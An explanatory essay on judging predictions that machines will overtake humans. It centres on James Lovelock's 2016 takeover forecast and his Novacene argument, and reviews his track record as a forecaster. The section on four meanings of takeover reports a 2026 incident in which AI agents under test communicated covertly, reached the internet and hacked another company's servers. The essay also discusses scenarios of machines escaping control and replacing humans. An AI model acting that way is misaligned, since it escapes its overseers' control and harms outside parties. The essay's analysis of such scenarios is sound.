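# Predictions that machines will overtake humans, and how to judge them

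## What does it mean to predict that machines will overtake humans?

Scientists and writers have predicted since at least the 1860s that machines will surpass, rule or replace humans. Many gave reasons and some gave dates, but few said what would prove them wrong. James Lovelock, the English scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, is a good example. On 30 September 2016, when he was 97, the Guardian published an interview with him under the headline "Before the end of this century, robots will have taken over". Climate scientists annotated the interview for Science Feedback's *Analysis of "James Lovelock"*. A magazine in Dorset, where Lovelock lived, discussed the robots instead. In Marshwood Vale's *Up Front 11/16* (2016), the editor describes them as taking over "the world".

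Unlike most predictions of its kind, this one has a deadline, but nobody could mark it right or wrong. On 31 December 2100, one person might call it true because machines do nearly everything in warehouses, trading floors and cockpits. Another might call it false because people still vote, own the machines and can switch them off. Both could have their facts right and still disagree about what counts as overtaking humans. The word "robots" is unclear too. The journalist Bryan Appleyard, who wrote a book on the subject with Lovelock, reports that Lovelock's "cyborgs" already exist as computer programs, so they need no metal bodies.

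Vagueness is a common fault in old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed many of them for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. One, from 1964, was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess counts, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but on most other readings it failed. Muehlhauser accepts that people can judge a vague forecast when every reasonable reading gives the same answer. On any reading, Lovelock's forecast will be wrong if machines have stalled by 2100 and right if they run a planet without people, but for a great many outcomes in between, the answer would depend on the reading.

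### Four meanings of "takeover"

The mildest meaning is that machines will surpass people in ability. Such a machine would beat the best human at any task, whether drafting a contract, diagnosing a rash or folding laundry. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surpassing people doesn't by itself put them out of work. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, and grandmasters still make a living.

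Displacement from work is a different event from being outperformed or losing control. A machine can displace a worker without being better at the job. A supermarket's self-checkout, for example, is clumsier than a good cashier but costs less. People can also lose their jobs to machines and still control them. In a town whose law firm, call centre and bus depot run without staff, residents who live on a payment from the state may still elect the council that sets the rules for the machines.

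AI researchers give very different dates for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and for all occupations becoming fully automatable. In a 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined answers gave the first an even chance by 2047, provided science continues undisrupted, and the second an even chance only by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, explain that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't quite fit the definition from AI Impacts, which counts labour as fully automated once machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not an employer buys one. An occupation is roughly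 a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap is probably due in good part to how the questions made people picture the future. Both dates may also be outdated, since AI Impacts has published a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle.

The third meaning is that machines escape human control. A system might keep running after engineers order it to stop, or copy itself to computers they can't reach. A small case occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI unexpectedly found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. They did this without outdoing people at everything or taking anyone's job. A takeover in this sense would be a lasting escape on a scale that nobody could undo. Even then, people might remain the dominant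 species, living with a system they could no longer switch off.

The last meaning is that machines replace humans as the dominant form of life. They would mine the ore, build their own successors and decide how land is used. By 2019 Lovelock clearly had this in mind, though his picture was gentler than the headline suggests. In Appleyard's account, the cyborgs will rule by the end of the century and find us as slow-witted as plants, but they will need us. In *James Lovelock*, a Science Focus interview about his ideas, Lovelock said that the cyborgs would have to join humans in keeping the planet cool, and that he saw no need for the battles shown in Hollywood films. Replacement could also happen without a revolt, if people legally and willingly handed over one decision after another until machines made them all.

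Keeping these meanings apart resolves some disagreements, but not all. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and fiction

Different kinds of statements also commit their authors to different things. A forecast is a statement about the future that people can judge true or false by a given date, ideally with a probability. Its author accepts being wrong if the predicted event doesn't happen.

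In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) come close to the ideal. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of AI models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They conclude that, if recent trends persist, the leading language models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, with success rates of 88–97%.

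This claim is modest compared with Lovelock's. It excludes manual work, it predicts only adequate work whereas Lovelock's cyborgs outthink everyone, and it doesn't cover who will keep their jobs. Predictions tend to claim less when they are made more precise. The 88–97% is a success rate on tasks, which a reader could easily mistake for confidence in the forecast. The forecast is also conditional on the trend continuing, so if the trend breaks, it would be fair to say that the forecast no longer applies.

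A scenario is a description of one way things could go. Its author claims that it is possible, internally consistent and worth preparing for. Sarma and colleagues compare it with military planning, where defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They want governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same way. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A detailed scenario can mislead readers because it feels more convincing than a bare one, even though each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true.

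Someone who gives a warning says that something bad will or may happen, at least partly so that people will prevent it. The warning implies that the danger is real if nobody acts and that acting could help. The Marshwood Vale editorial mentions Lovelock alongside the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, who was giving a warning. Harris had said in a talk that gains in AI "could ultimately destroy us" and that people were failing to see the danger. If people listen to Harris and nothing terrible happens, his warning has worked, but a forecaster who had said that AI would destroy us would have been wrong.

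A writer can tell a story about the future without claiming that it will happen. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" and has the robots revolt, yet no one counts it as a failed forecast. Čapek may well have wanted to warn his audience, but the play can succeed on stage even if robots never revolt.

Lovelock's sentence is phrased as a forecast but lacks most of what a forecast needs. It isn't much of a warning either, since he was calm about the prospect.

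### What a checkable claim needs

Decision analysts use a simple test of whether a claim is clear enough. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues call it the clairvoyance test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A claim passes if someone who knows the whole future could settle it without asking what the claim means.

A claim passes the test by having a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for judging it true or false. Tetlock and colleagues asked experts how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and they counted a country only if it officially declared that it had them and backed the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. This rule is clear, but it misses something many people would care about. It counts Israel as a "no" because Israel has never said it has nuclear weapons, though most specialists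 believe it does.

A clairvoyant judging Lovelock's prediction would have to ask whether software counts as a robot, what the robots take over, and how much of it they need to control. She could immediately judge the claim that no country will have a human head of government on 31 December 2100. But Lovelock might fairly object that he did not mean that, since machines could run everything with a human prime minister as a figurehead.

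A prediction that passes the test may still be hard to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The forecast is clear, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and when it falls due. Muehlhauser calls a forecast long-range if its horizon is ten years or more, and Lovelock's was about 84 years. In the same interview, according to Science Feedback, Lovelock called anyone who tries to predict more than five to ten years ahead "a bit of an idiot". He died in 2022, before his forecast could be checked.

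A long horizon also changes how bold a claim is, because a prediction that sounds reckless may require only a small yearly risk. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war, where a 1% chance each year comes to 63.4% over a century. (People who mistakenly add the yearly chances get 100%, and those who average them get 1%.) Over Lovelock's 84 years, a 1% yearly chance would come to about 57%.

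To judge whether a figure like 1% is sensible, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance that a country will acquire nuclear weapons, they can count how many countries without them acquired them in an earlier 25-year period, then adjust the estimate if the country is building centrifuges. Machine takeover has no obvious reference class, and much of the disagreement about it arises when forecasters choose one, before they consider the technology itself. Someone thinking of jobs may count earlier inventions that people expected to end human work, which suggests a low figure, while someone thinking of replacement may count animals that lost their habitat to a more intelligent species, which suggests a high one.

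### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster should also say how sure he is. Muehlhauser explains that if half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if he claimed 50% confidence in each, but a poor one if he claimed 90%. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% claims come true about 70% of the time.

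Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so a single prediction can't show that its author is well calibrated. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows much. Anyone can give a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin and be almost perfectly calibrated without knowing how any toss will land.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the actual outcomes. To score a forecast, you subtract the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) from the stated probability and square the difference. A forecaster's score is the average over all his forecasts, and lower is better. Confident errors raise the score more than hesitant ones. If a claim proves false, a person who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while a person who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

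| Probability given | Score if the claim proves false | Score if it proves true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that a claim has a 60% chance of being true. If she reports 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 90% to sound impressive, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. Taken literally, Lovelock's "will have" means 100%, which would earn a perfect score if he is right and the worst possible score if he is wrong. But without a resolution criterion, there is no outcome to subtract, so the score can't be calculated. Muehlhauser also cautions about comparing people by their scores, since forecasting the weather is easier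 than forecasting rare disasters.

A reader can judge such a prediction by asking what exactly the author is claiming, why anyone should believe it, and how the author's earlier predictions have turned out. As Lovelock later explained his claim, machines would replace humans without a war. His main reason was that machines would think thousands of times faster than people. He had also predicted that 80% of humanity would be dead by the end of the same century, but by the 2016 interview he had changed his mind about the climate.

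## What did James Lovelock predict, and on what grounds?

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was an English chemist and inventor with no comparable experience in AI. His ideas about machines grew out of his ideas about the Earth. He left Britain's National Institute for Medical Research in 1961 and worked independently afterwards. His best-known instrument, the electron capture detector, finds minute traces of chemicals in air. He took one on a ship to the Antarctic and, along the way, found chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that later turned out to damage the ozone layer.

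### The Gaia hypothesis

In the 1960s NASA asked Lovelock to help it look for life on Mars. The plan was to land a probe and scoop up some soil, but Lovelock compared the atmospheres of Mars and Earth, as Appleyard recounts in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* (2020). Martian air is nearly all carbon dioxide and is chemically stable. Earth's air contains oxygen and methane, which react with each other and would be used up if living things didn't keep producing them. Lovelock concluded that Mars was dead, and he began to think that life on Earth controls its own surroundings.

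He and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed this in the 1970s into the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things, air, oceans and rocks form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. Temperature was an important part of his case. Meehan Crist quotes his figures in *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a London Review of Books essay on Lovelock's book about machines: the Sun's output has risen by 20% over 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Lovelock argued that life had prevented this by keeping the planet cool.

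Biologists asked how organisms that compete with one another could regulate a planet's temperature. Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow under a slowly brightening sun. Black daisies absorb heat, so they thrive while the planet is cold and warm it. As the planet gets hotter, white daisies spread, reflect sunlight and cool it. The temperature stays suitable for daisies without any of them aiming to regulate it.

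Daisyworld shows that this kind of regulation is possible, but not that the Earth has it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism". Watson himself later preferred the explanation that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay steady. If so, people would find themselves on a stable planet even if the stability was luck. Scientists now generally accept the milder claim that life strongly affects the air and the climate. When the Geological Society gave Lovelock its Wollaston Medal in 2006, its president credited the hypothesis with opening a new field of Earth science, according to The New York Review of Books. Lovelock's forecast about machines depends on the stronger claim that even very clever machines couldn't do without life's cooling effect.

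### How the prediction changed

Lovelock at first thought a machine takeover was unlikely. He said so in a 2015 interview with Newsweek (dated from the writer's remark that he "will be 96 this year"). He could imagine computers becoming a self-sufficient form of life that would destroy carbon-based life and inherit the Earth. But he argued that computers are entirely rational, whereas true intelligence is intuitive, and "you can't do rational intuition". He expected people to merge with machines instead, and he already had a pacemaker himself.

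Lovelock had changed his mind by the time of his Guardian interview in September 2016. He worded the claim slightly more carefully than the headline that Science Feedback reproduces, putting "I think" in front of it and speaking of "what people call robots". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientist Who Created 'Gaia Theory' Isn't Worried About Global Warming* quotes him as saying that he had no idea whether robots would take over peacefully, and that they could stand far more warming than people can.

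In August 2018 Lovelock told BBC radio that it wouldn't be too long before forms of life based on AI "take over and run the planet for heaven knows how long", but this time he set no deadline. Griffin (2018), in *Environmental expert James Lovelock says humans may have had their day*, reports that Lovelock called existing AI trivial.

Lovelock gave the fullest version of his prediction in *Novacene*, a book published in 2019 around his hundredth birthday. The title is his name for a new age in which "cyborgs" succeed humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. In an extract that Nautilus published as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he uses the 1960 definition of a cyborg, an organism as self-sufficient as a person but built from engineered materials. Most people use the word for a mixture of flesh and machine, which is roughly what Lovelock, in 2015, had expected people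 to become. His cyborgs could be as small as a microbe or as big as a bus, and he liked to picture them as spheres. When the science writer Corey Powell suggested that they might exist only inside computers, Lovelock agreed that they might.

Some of the wording in the book may not be Lovelock's own. His 55,000-word text baffled his publisher, and Appleyard spent three months shortening it, organising it and adding what he calls "some poetry". This matters for the deadline of 2100, which seems to rest on one spoken sentence from 2016. Appleyard wrote in 2019 that cyborgs would rule by the end of the century, but he was summarising, not quoting. Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, found that Lovelock never defines "soon" in the book, so it could mean decades or millennia. When Powell asked whether the new era could emerge within another century,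 Lovelock called it "a wonderful thought" and said that if it did, the world would be an exciting place. He told Science Focus that the arrival of hyperintelligent beings was "very difficult to predict".

Lovelock was also unclear about how long the cyborgs would last. Appleyard reports that Lovelock expected the Novacene to last about a century because everything in it would happen so fast. But Lovelock told Powell that it would be the final era of life on Earth, and he estimated that the planet could stay habitable for several hundred million years.

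### Why he changed his mind

The most likely cause is AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player at Go, a board game that is harder for computers than chess. Strong Go players often choose moves by a feel for the position that they can't fully explain. A program that beat them seemed to have this kind of intuition, which Lovelock had said computers couldn't have.

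Lovelock told Science Focus that AlphaGo was "an enormous step forward" and that DeepMind took an even bigger one in 2017. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human examples. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. AlphaZero became Lovelock's main evidence in 2019, though it can't have prompted the 2016 statement because it didn't exist then.

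Lovelock was open about changing his mind. When Prospect asked him, in *What is the first news event you can recall?*, for one thing he had changed his mind about, he replied that doing so was "a frequent event".

### The argument in *Novacene*

Lovelock would probably have disliked seeing his argument set out in steps. The writer of The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* found that the most impassioned argument in the book was against step-by-step thinking, which Lovelock believed crowds out intuition. He said that most of his inventions had come to him by intuition. That may well be how he came by this idea too, but readers who don't share the intuition can only check the reasons. They have little else to check, because the book has no references. The steps are roughly these:

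1. Signals travel about 10,000 times faster along copper wire than along nerves.
2. Electronic beings will therefore think about 10,000 times faster than people.
3. AlphaZero taught itself, and later systems will go on to improve and copy themselves.
4. Natural selection will work on those copies as it does on all life, and a new kingdom of nature will result.
5. The new beings will need a cool planet, and they will need living things to keep it cool, so they will live in peace with us.

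#### Does speed make a mind?

Lovelock was right that wires are faster than nerves, but his figure of 10,000 times is too low. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second and copper wire carries them at about 200 million, so the ratio is about two million. He was loose with such numbers. He used 10,000 for wires compared with nerves, for cyborgs compared with people and, when talking to Powell, for people compared with plants. In the Nautilus extract, he says a cell takes one second to respond to light and a cyborg takes a femtosecond, which he calls a million million times faster. The correct figure is a thousand times larger.

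But fast signals don't guarantee fast thinking. A pocket calculator works at electronic speed and isn't more intelligent than its owner. The time a thought takes also depends on how many operations it needs and how many can happen at once, and a human brain has tens of billions of slow nerve cells working in parallel. Fast thinking isn't always good thinking, either. A poor mathematician with 10,000 years to work might prove some remarkable theorems, or might keep returning to the same ideas without making progress.

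If a machine could already think as well as a person, its speed would let it do 10,000 years of thinking in one year, though it would still have to wait as long as anyone else for a seed to sprout or a drug trial to finish. Lovelock's argument from speed is therefore a reason to expect machines to pull far ahead once they have caught up, but it gives no reason to think that they will catch up. In an academic review also titled *Novacene*, Krzanowski (2021) objects that nobody knows what human intelligence depends on, or whether it could run on other materials. Lovelock conceded that people can't measure an intelligence greater than their own, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that cyborgs will be "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us".

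#### What did AlphaZero show?

Lovelock relied on AlphaZero to show that machines would catch up. Krzanowski thinks the program is amazing but not even close to human intelligence, and he criticises Lovelock for treating it as a turning point in evolution. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and favouring the kinds of moves that led to wins. This works well when the rules never change, a computer can simulate the game exactly, and the winner is always clear. Running a hospital or a farm offers none of these advantages. DeepMind's engineers also wrote the learning procedure, picked the games and supplied the computers. Learning to play chess better did not make AlphaZero better at designing such programs.

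In Lovelock's defence, he never claimed AlphaZero was enough. He told Science Focus that the new life would go far beyond AlphaZero's autonomy, and the program was a reasonable sign of where things were heading. Krzanowski's remark that machines were ahead only in narrow areas has also become dated since 2021. The language models that Mertens and colleagues studied, for example, can cope with text-based work from many occupations. But those models first learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they are poor evidence for the independence that impressed Lovelock.

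He also expected progress to speed up, with big steps taking years, then months and finally seconds. He based this on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Crist points out that this growth has shown signs of slowing. Even if it hadn't, steady doubling wouldn't produce steps that last seconds, since each doubling would still take two years. Lovelock must also assume that better machines will shorten the time it takes to build the next ones. Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd and disliked most of it, agrees that technological improvements make further improvements easier, so that an AI future could go through enormous changes in hours.

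#### Will machines evolve?

Lovelock said that whichever organism leaves the most progeny succeeds, and that this rule applies in "all realms". The novelist Samuel Butler and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made similar arguments before him. But natural selection requires things that copy themselves, with small inherited differences that affect how many further copies they make. AlphaZero had no offspring, and DeepMind's staff decided what to build next, much as a dog breeder decides which puppies to keep. A single game-playing program isn't a species, and Krzanowski notes that Lovelock never explains how it would become one.

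Lovelock answered the point about human help by saying that nature has no source of ultrafine wires of pure, unbroken metal, so electronic life could never have started without people as its parents. He still considered this evolution. That seems fair, since wheat also evolved while farmers chose the seed, but their choices produced wheat that suited them. Likewise, as long as people decide which machines to copy, the common machines will be the ones people find useful. Lovelock's new kingdom of nature requires machines that can run their own mines and factories and copy themselves whether or not anyone wants more of them, and he doesn't describe how they would reach that point.

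Chivers also objects that if Lovelock's readers accept that the outcome of AI is inevitable, they have no reason to try to improve it. He thinks the outcome depends on how people build AI and what they tell it to do.

#### Would the cyborgs need us?

Lovelock argued that cyborgs would have to look after the living world because they would suffer from heat about as much as people do. As he put it in the book, "Gaia will keep the peace." This is the most original part of his argument, and the weakest. He asked Appleyard to compare a slate roof with a nearby conifer on a hot day. The tree is cooler because it evaporates water. Lovelock argued that forests and sea life do something similar for the whole planet, and that silicon life could not do it alone.

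By 2019 Lovelock thought that heat would make cyborgs and people allies, but he had recently believed nearly the opposite. In 2015 he told Newsweek that a heat-resistant form of life, perhaps based on silicon, might survive for hundreds of millions of years after carbon-based life had become impossible. In 2016 he said that robots would hardly care about the temperature, though they wouldn't want Gaia "messed about too much".

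Crist objects that even if cyborgs did need living things, they might not need humans. Her own account of how life cools the planet is about trees, fungi, whales and plankton. Humans are currently heating it, so a cyborg that wanted a cool Earth might sensibly get rid of them while keeping the plankton. When Science Focus asked Lovelock why the cyborgs would need us, he replied that humans contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism. But beings that think 10,000 times faster than people would have little use for human intelligence.

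They might not need living things either. In the same interview Lovelock said that cyborgs could cool the Earth without help from trees, by putting up mirrors to reflect sunlight away. Chivers asks what would stop such powerful beings from stripping away the warm atmosphere or turning the whole planet into computer memory. Lovelock told Powell that time would seem so stretched to them that they might not care about a danger as far off as the brightening Sun.

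The best argument for Lovelock's view is that clever cyborgs would be cautious. The present system has kept the Earth habitable for billions of years, nowhere else in the solar system is better, and a failed attempt to replace it could kill everyone, including the cyborgs. This gives them a decent reason to leave the forests and oceans alone for a while. It gives people much less protection, because being useful to a stronger species doesn't guarantee good treatment, as humans' treatment of chickens shows. Lovelock himself thought that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans, as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

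He also predicted the truce only for the early stages, writing that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least". Chivers quotes his prediction that in the end "organic Gaia will probably die" and an electronic system will replace it. Powell takes this to mean that cyborgs will eventually remake the planet to suit themselves, in ways that could well be deadly for people.

### Which takeover did he predict?

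Lovelock didn't always accept that he was predicting a takeover. He told Science Focus that Hollywood's idea of robots that follow humans and take over the planet was "absolute nonsense". He told Appleyard, "This isn't a takeover of the world, it's an evolution." He compared it to the arrival of mammals, which changed things without removing everything that had lived before. That is an odd example for someone expecting rapid change, since dinosaurs remained dominant for well over 100 million years after mammals appeared.

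Lovelock objected to the idea of war and humanoid robots, but he still expected machines to replace humans as the dominant form of life, the strongest of the four senses of takeover. He thought machines would surpass people in ability and that people would lose control of them as a result. In the Nautilus extract he writes that we will be no more in charge of the cyborgs than a pet is in charge of its owner. Jobs are barely part of this prediction, and a world in which machines did all the work while people still governed them would fall well short of it.

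Lovelock never said how probable any of this was, and his reviewers disagreed about how confident he was. Crist noticed how often he writes "maybe" and "perhaps", and classed the book as speculation rather than prediction. Chivers thought that Lovelock considered the Novacene inevitable.

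## How good was Lovelock's own record as a forecaster?

When Lovelock predicted that robots would take over, he was already known for accurate predictions. Eight years earlier, in *Enjoy life while you can*, Aitkenhead (2008), the Guardian journalist who later heard his robot prediction, had praised the "consistent accuracy" of his forecasts. Her main example was a story Lovelock told her about himself.

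### Mars and Shell

Lovelock's best result was his claim in the 1960s that Mars is lifeless, which he based on the chemistry of its air. In *The End of Eden*, Michael Powell (2006) reports that Lovelock doubted NASA's plan to search the soil for life, because the lander might come down in the wrong spot or Martian life might not be bacterial. Testing the air avoids both problems, because gases spread around the whole planet.

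NASA's two Viking landers tested the Martian soil in 1976. One experiment gave a result that a few scientists still interpret as evidence of life, but most attribute it to soil chemistry, and no later mission has found anything living. Lovelock could still be wrong if microbes live deep underground. Even so, he made his prediction before the landings and gave a reason that other chemists could check. He was also describing Mars as it already was, so he didn't have to guess what anyone would invent or decide.

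The Shell story is harder to credit. Lovelock told Aitkenhead that in 1965 the oil company asked various experts what the world would look like in 2000. Others talked about fusion-powered hovercraft, while he said the environment would be getting bad enough to "seriously affect their business". If he did say this, he was broadly right about the environment 35 years ahead. It is less clear that the environment had seriously affected Shell's business by 2000, since the company was still selling oil and gas at a large profit.

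The story seems to rest on Lovelock's own memory. DeSmog's *The Lovelock Papers* (2026) describes the confidential reports he wrote for Shell between 1966 and 1968 but doesn't mention any advice about 2000. The first report does show that he saw a problem early. He called it "almost certain" that the climate was worsening and thought burning fuel was probably responsible.

But the worsening he had in mind was mainly cooling, as the historian of science Leah Aronowsky points out in *Gas Guzzling Gaia* (2021). Average temperatures had been falling since about 1940, and some scientists thought the cause was particles from burning fuel, which blocked sunlight. Lovelock told Shell that the cooling might continue and even speed up as snow spread and reflected more of the Sun's heat. He was right that burning fuel was changing the climate, but the world has warmed since the 1970s.

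His concern didn't last. By 1971 he had found that marine algae give off a sulphur gas that forms haze, and he suggested that the living world might be cancelling out the warming from carbon dioxide. He wrote that combustion gases might be among the least harmful things people did to the planet. He took comfort from the peppered moth, which had evolved darker wings to match sooty trees. By 1985 he was worried again, and in a lecture for Shell that DeSmog found in his archive, he warned that "we also will be eaten if we transgress too far".

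### The all-clear on CFCs

Lovelock's clearest mistake was in his own field. After finding chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air over the Atlantic with his own detector, he wrote in Nature in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard", a phrase the NZ Herald later criticised him for. The next year two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherry Rowland, described one. CFCs had seemed safe because they are so stable, but that stability lets them survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

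Lovelock may only have meant that nobody would be poisoned by breathing CFCs. He later complained that people couldn't tell the difference between detecting a chemical and being in danger from it, and he had a point about toxicity at a few parts per trillion. But he went on defending CFCs after Molina and Rowland had explained the real hazard. In 1975 he testified before the US Congress as an expert witness recruited by DuPont, the world's largest supplier of CFCs. He said that the sea produced up to 25 million tons a year of another chlorine compound, methyl chloride, and that this accounted for three-quarters of the chlorine in the atmosphere.

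Aronowsky explains that this argument is weak because methyl chloride is much less stable than CFCs, so nearly all of it would react before it reached the ozone layer. Even without that flaw, the argument would have been poor, since a natural source of chlorine doesn't make an additional source harmless. Lovelock had measured the chemicals himself, but his reassurance was unjustified, and unjustified reassurance can do more damage than an unjustified alarm. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out.

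### The climate forecasts

In *The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever*, published in the Independent in January 2006, Lovelock (2006) predicted that temperatures would rise this century by 8°C in temperate regions and 5°C in the tropics. He wrote that before the century ended, billions of people would die and "the few breeding pairs of people that survive will be in the Arctic".

He made more forecasts in interviews over the next three years, some with much nearer dates. In September 2006 he told Michael Powell that people would be able to sail to the North Pole by 2020 or 2025. Powell also reported that he expected the Earth to warm by at least 10 degrees within a decade or two. Powell was writing for an American newspaper, so he presumably meant Fahrenheit, which would be at least 5.6°C. The Earth actually warmed by about half a degree Celsius in the two decades to September 2026.

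In a 2009 Reuters interview, reposted by *Heal Our Planet Earth* (2009), Lovelock said the world's population could fall to a billion or fewer. The same article includes a forecast that European cities will average 43°C in summer by 2040. Even in Rome, summer afternoons now average only a little over 30°C.

| Made | Claim | Due | Outcome by October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Mars has no life | Testable from 1976 | Right so far | Michael Powell |
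| 1965 | The environment will be a main problem for Shell | 2000 | Broadly right, if he said it | Aitkenhead |
| 1973 | CFCs pose no conceivable hazard | No date | Wrong | NZ Herald |
| 2006 | People can sail to the North Pole | 2020–2025 | Wrong: ice still covers the pole in summer | Michael Powell |
| 2006 | The Earth warms by at least 10 degrees | 2016–2026 | Wrong | Michael Powell |
| 2006 | Extreme weather is the norm and causes global devastation | 2020 | Wrong on most readings, but vague | Aitkenhead |
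| 2006 | Much of Europe is like the Sahara and parts of London are underwater | 2040 | Not yet due | Aitkenhead |
| 2009 | European cities average 43°C in summer | 2040 | Not yet due | *Heal Our Planet Earth* |
| 2006 | Billions have died and a few breeding pairs survive in the Arctic | 2100 | Not yet due; he backed away from it | Lovelock |
| 2008 | About 80% of people have been wiped out | 2100 | Not yet due; he backed away from it | Aitkenhead |

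The two forecasts for 2100 can't both be right. A few breeding pairs might be a few dozen people, whereas 20% of the population of 2008 is about 1.3 billion. In September 2006, Lovelock had also mentioned 200 million survivors. His estimate of how many people would survive the same catastrophe rose from almost none to more than a billion in about two years, and he gave no reason for the change. Three weeks after the Guardian printed his forecast for 2100, the Daily Mail also gave an earlier date, 2040, by which floods, drought and famine would cull the world's population, according to *In the media*, the list of press coverage on Lovelock's website.

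Climate scientists objected at the time. In 2006 David Archer of the University of Chicago reviewed Lovelock's book *The Revenge of Gaia* for RealClimate, a website on climate science. Archer admired Lovelock and had taught from his first Gaia book, but he could find no account in the new one of how civilisation would collapse. Lovelock argued mainly by analogy, comparing humanity's attempt to manage the planet to dialysis, which never works as well as a person's own kidneys. Archer thought it reasonable to expect nasty surprises from this, but he replied that Lovelock was going on "a feeling in his gut" and that no climate model produced anything as catastrophic as Lovelock predicted from human emissions.

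Archer thought that most working scientists would put the odds of disaster low, though not so low that people could ignore them. He cited a poll in which climate scientists put the chance of a lasting 25% fall in the world's economic activity at a few percent. Lovelock was predicting something far worse and wrote as if it were certain.

Some eminent people were kinder about the book. Michael Powell found that David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, had saluted it, and that the biologist Brian Heap thought it tightly argued, if perhaps too gloomy. But people can agree that warming is very dangerous without accepting Lovelock's claim that only a few breeding pairs of humans would survive in the Arctic. In Scientific American's *Visionary or Vision-Impaired?* (2012), the environmental scientist Melanie Lenart said that no other scientist had supported that claim. She also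 criticized his maps of past and future forests, which he had called "imaginary sketches". They showed forests covering the continents in ice ages and nearly vanishing in hot periods, whereas the fossil evidence indicates roughly the opposite. Lenart admitted that her respect for Lovelock had kept her from challenging him as much as she should have.

### How he changed his mind

In April 2012 Lovelock told MSNBC that he had been "alarmist". He said that "we were supposed to be halfway toward a frying world" by then, but that little had happened since 2000. Live Science's *'Gaia' Scientist Takes Back Climate Change Predictions* collected reactions. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, thought Lovelock was mostly returning to mainstream thinking, though with some misunderstandings. Kevin Trenberth of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research was harsher, saying, "The fact is he knows little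 or nothing about climate change."

Lovelock was right to withdraw the forecasts, but his reason was bad. Payne (2012), in *Climate change*, written for the website Carbon Brief, explains that surface temperatures vary from year to year as heat moves between the sea and the air. Since 1945, every period longer than 22 years had shown warming, but shorter periods, like the roughly twelve years Lovelock relied on, could show warming or cooling. More than 90% of the extra heat had gone into the oceans, which had kept warming. Lovelock had first expected far too much warming, then took a short lull as a sign that the climate was hardly changing.

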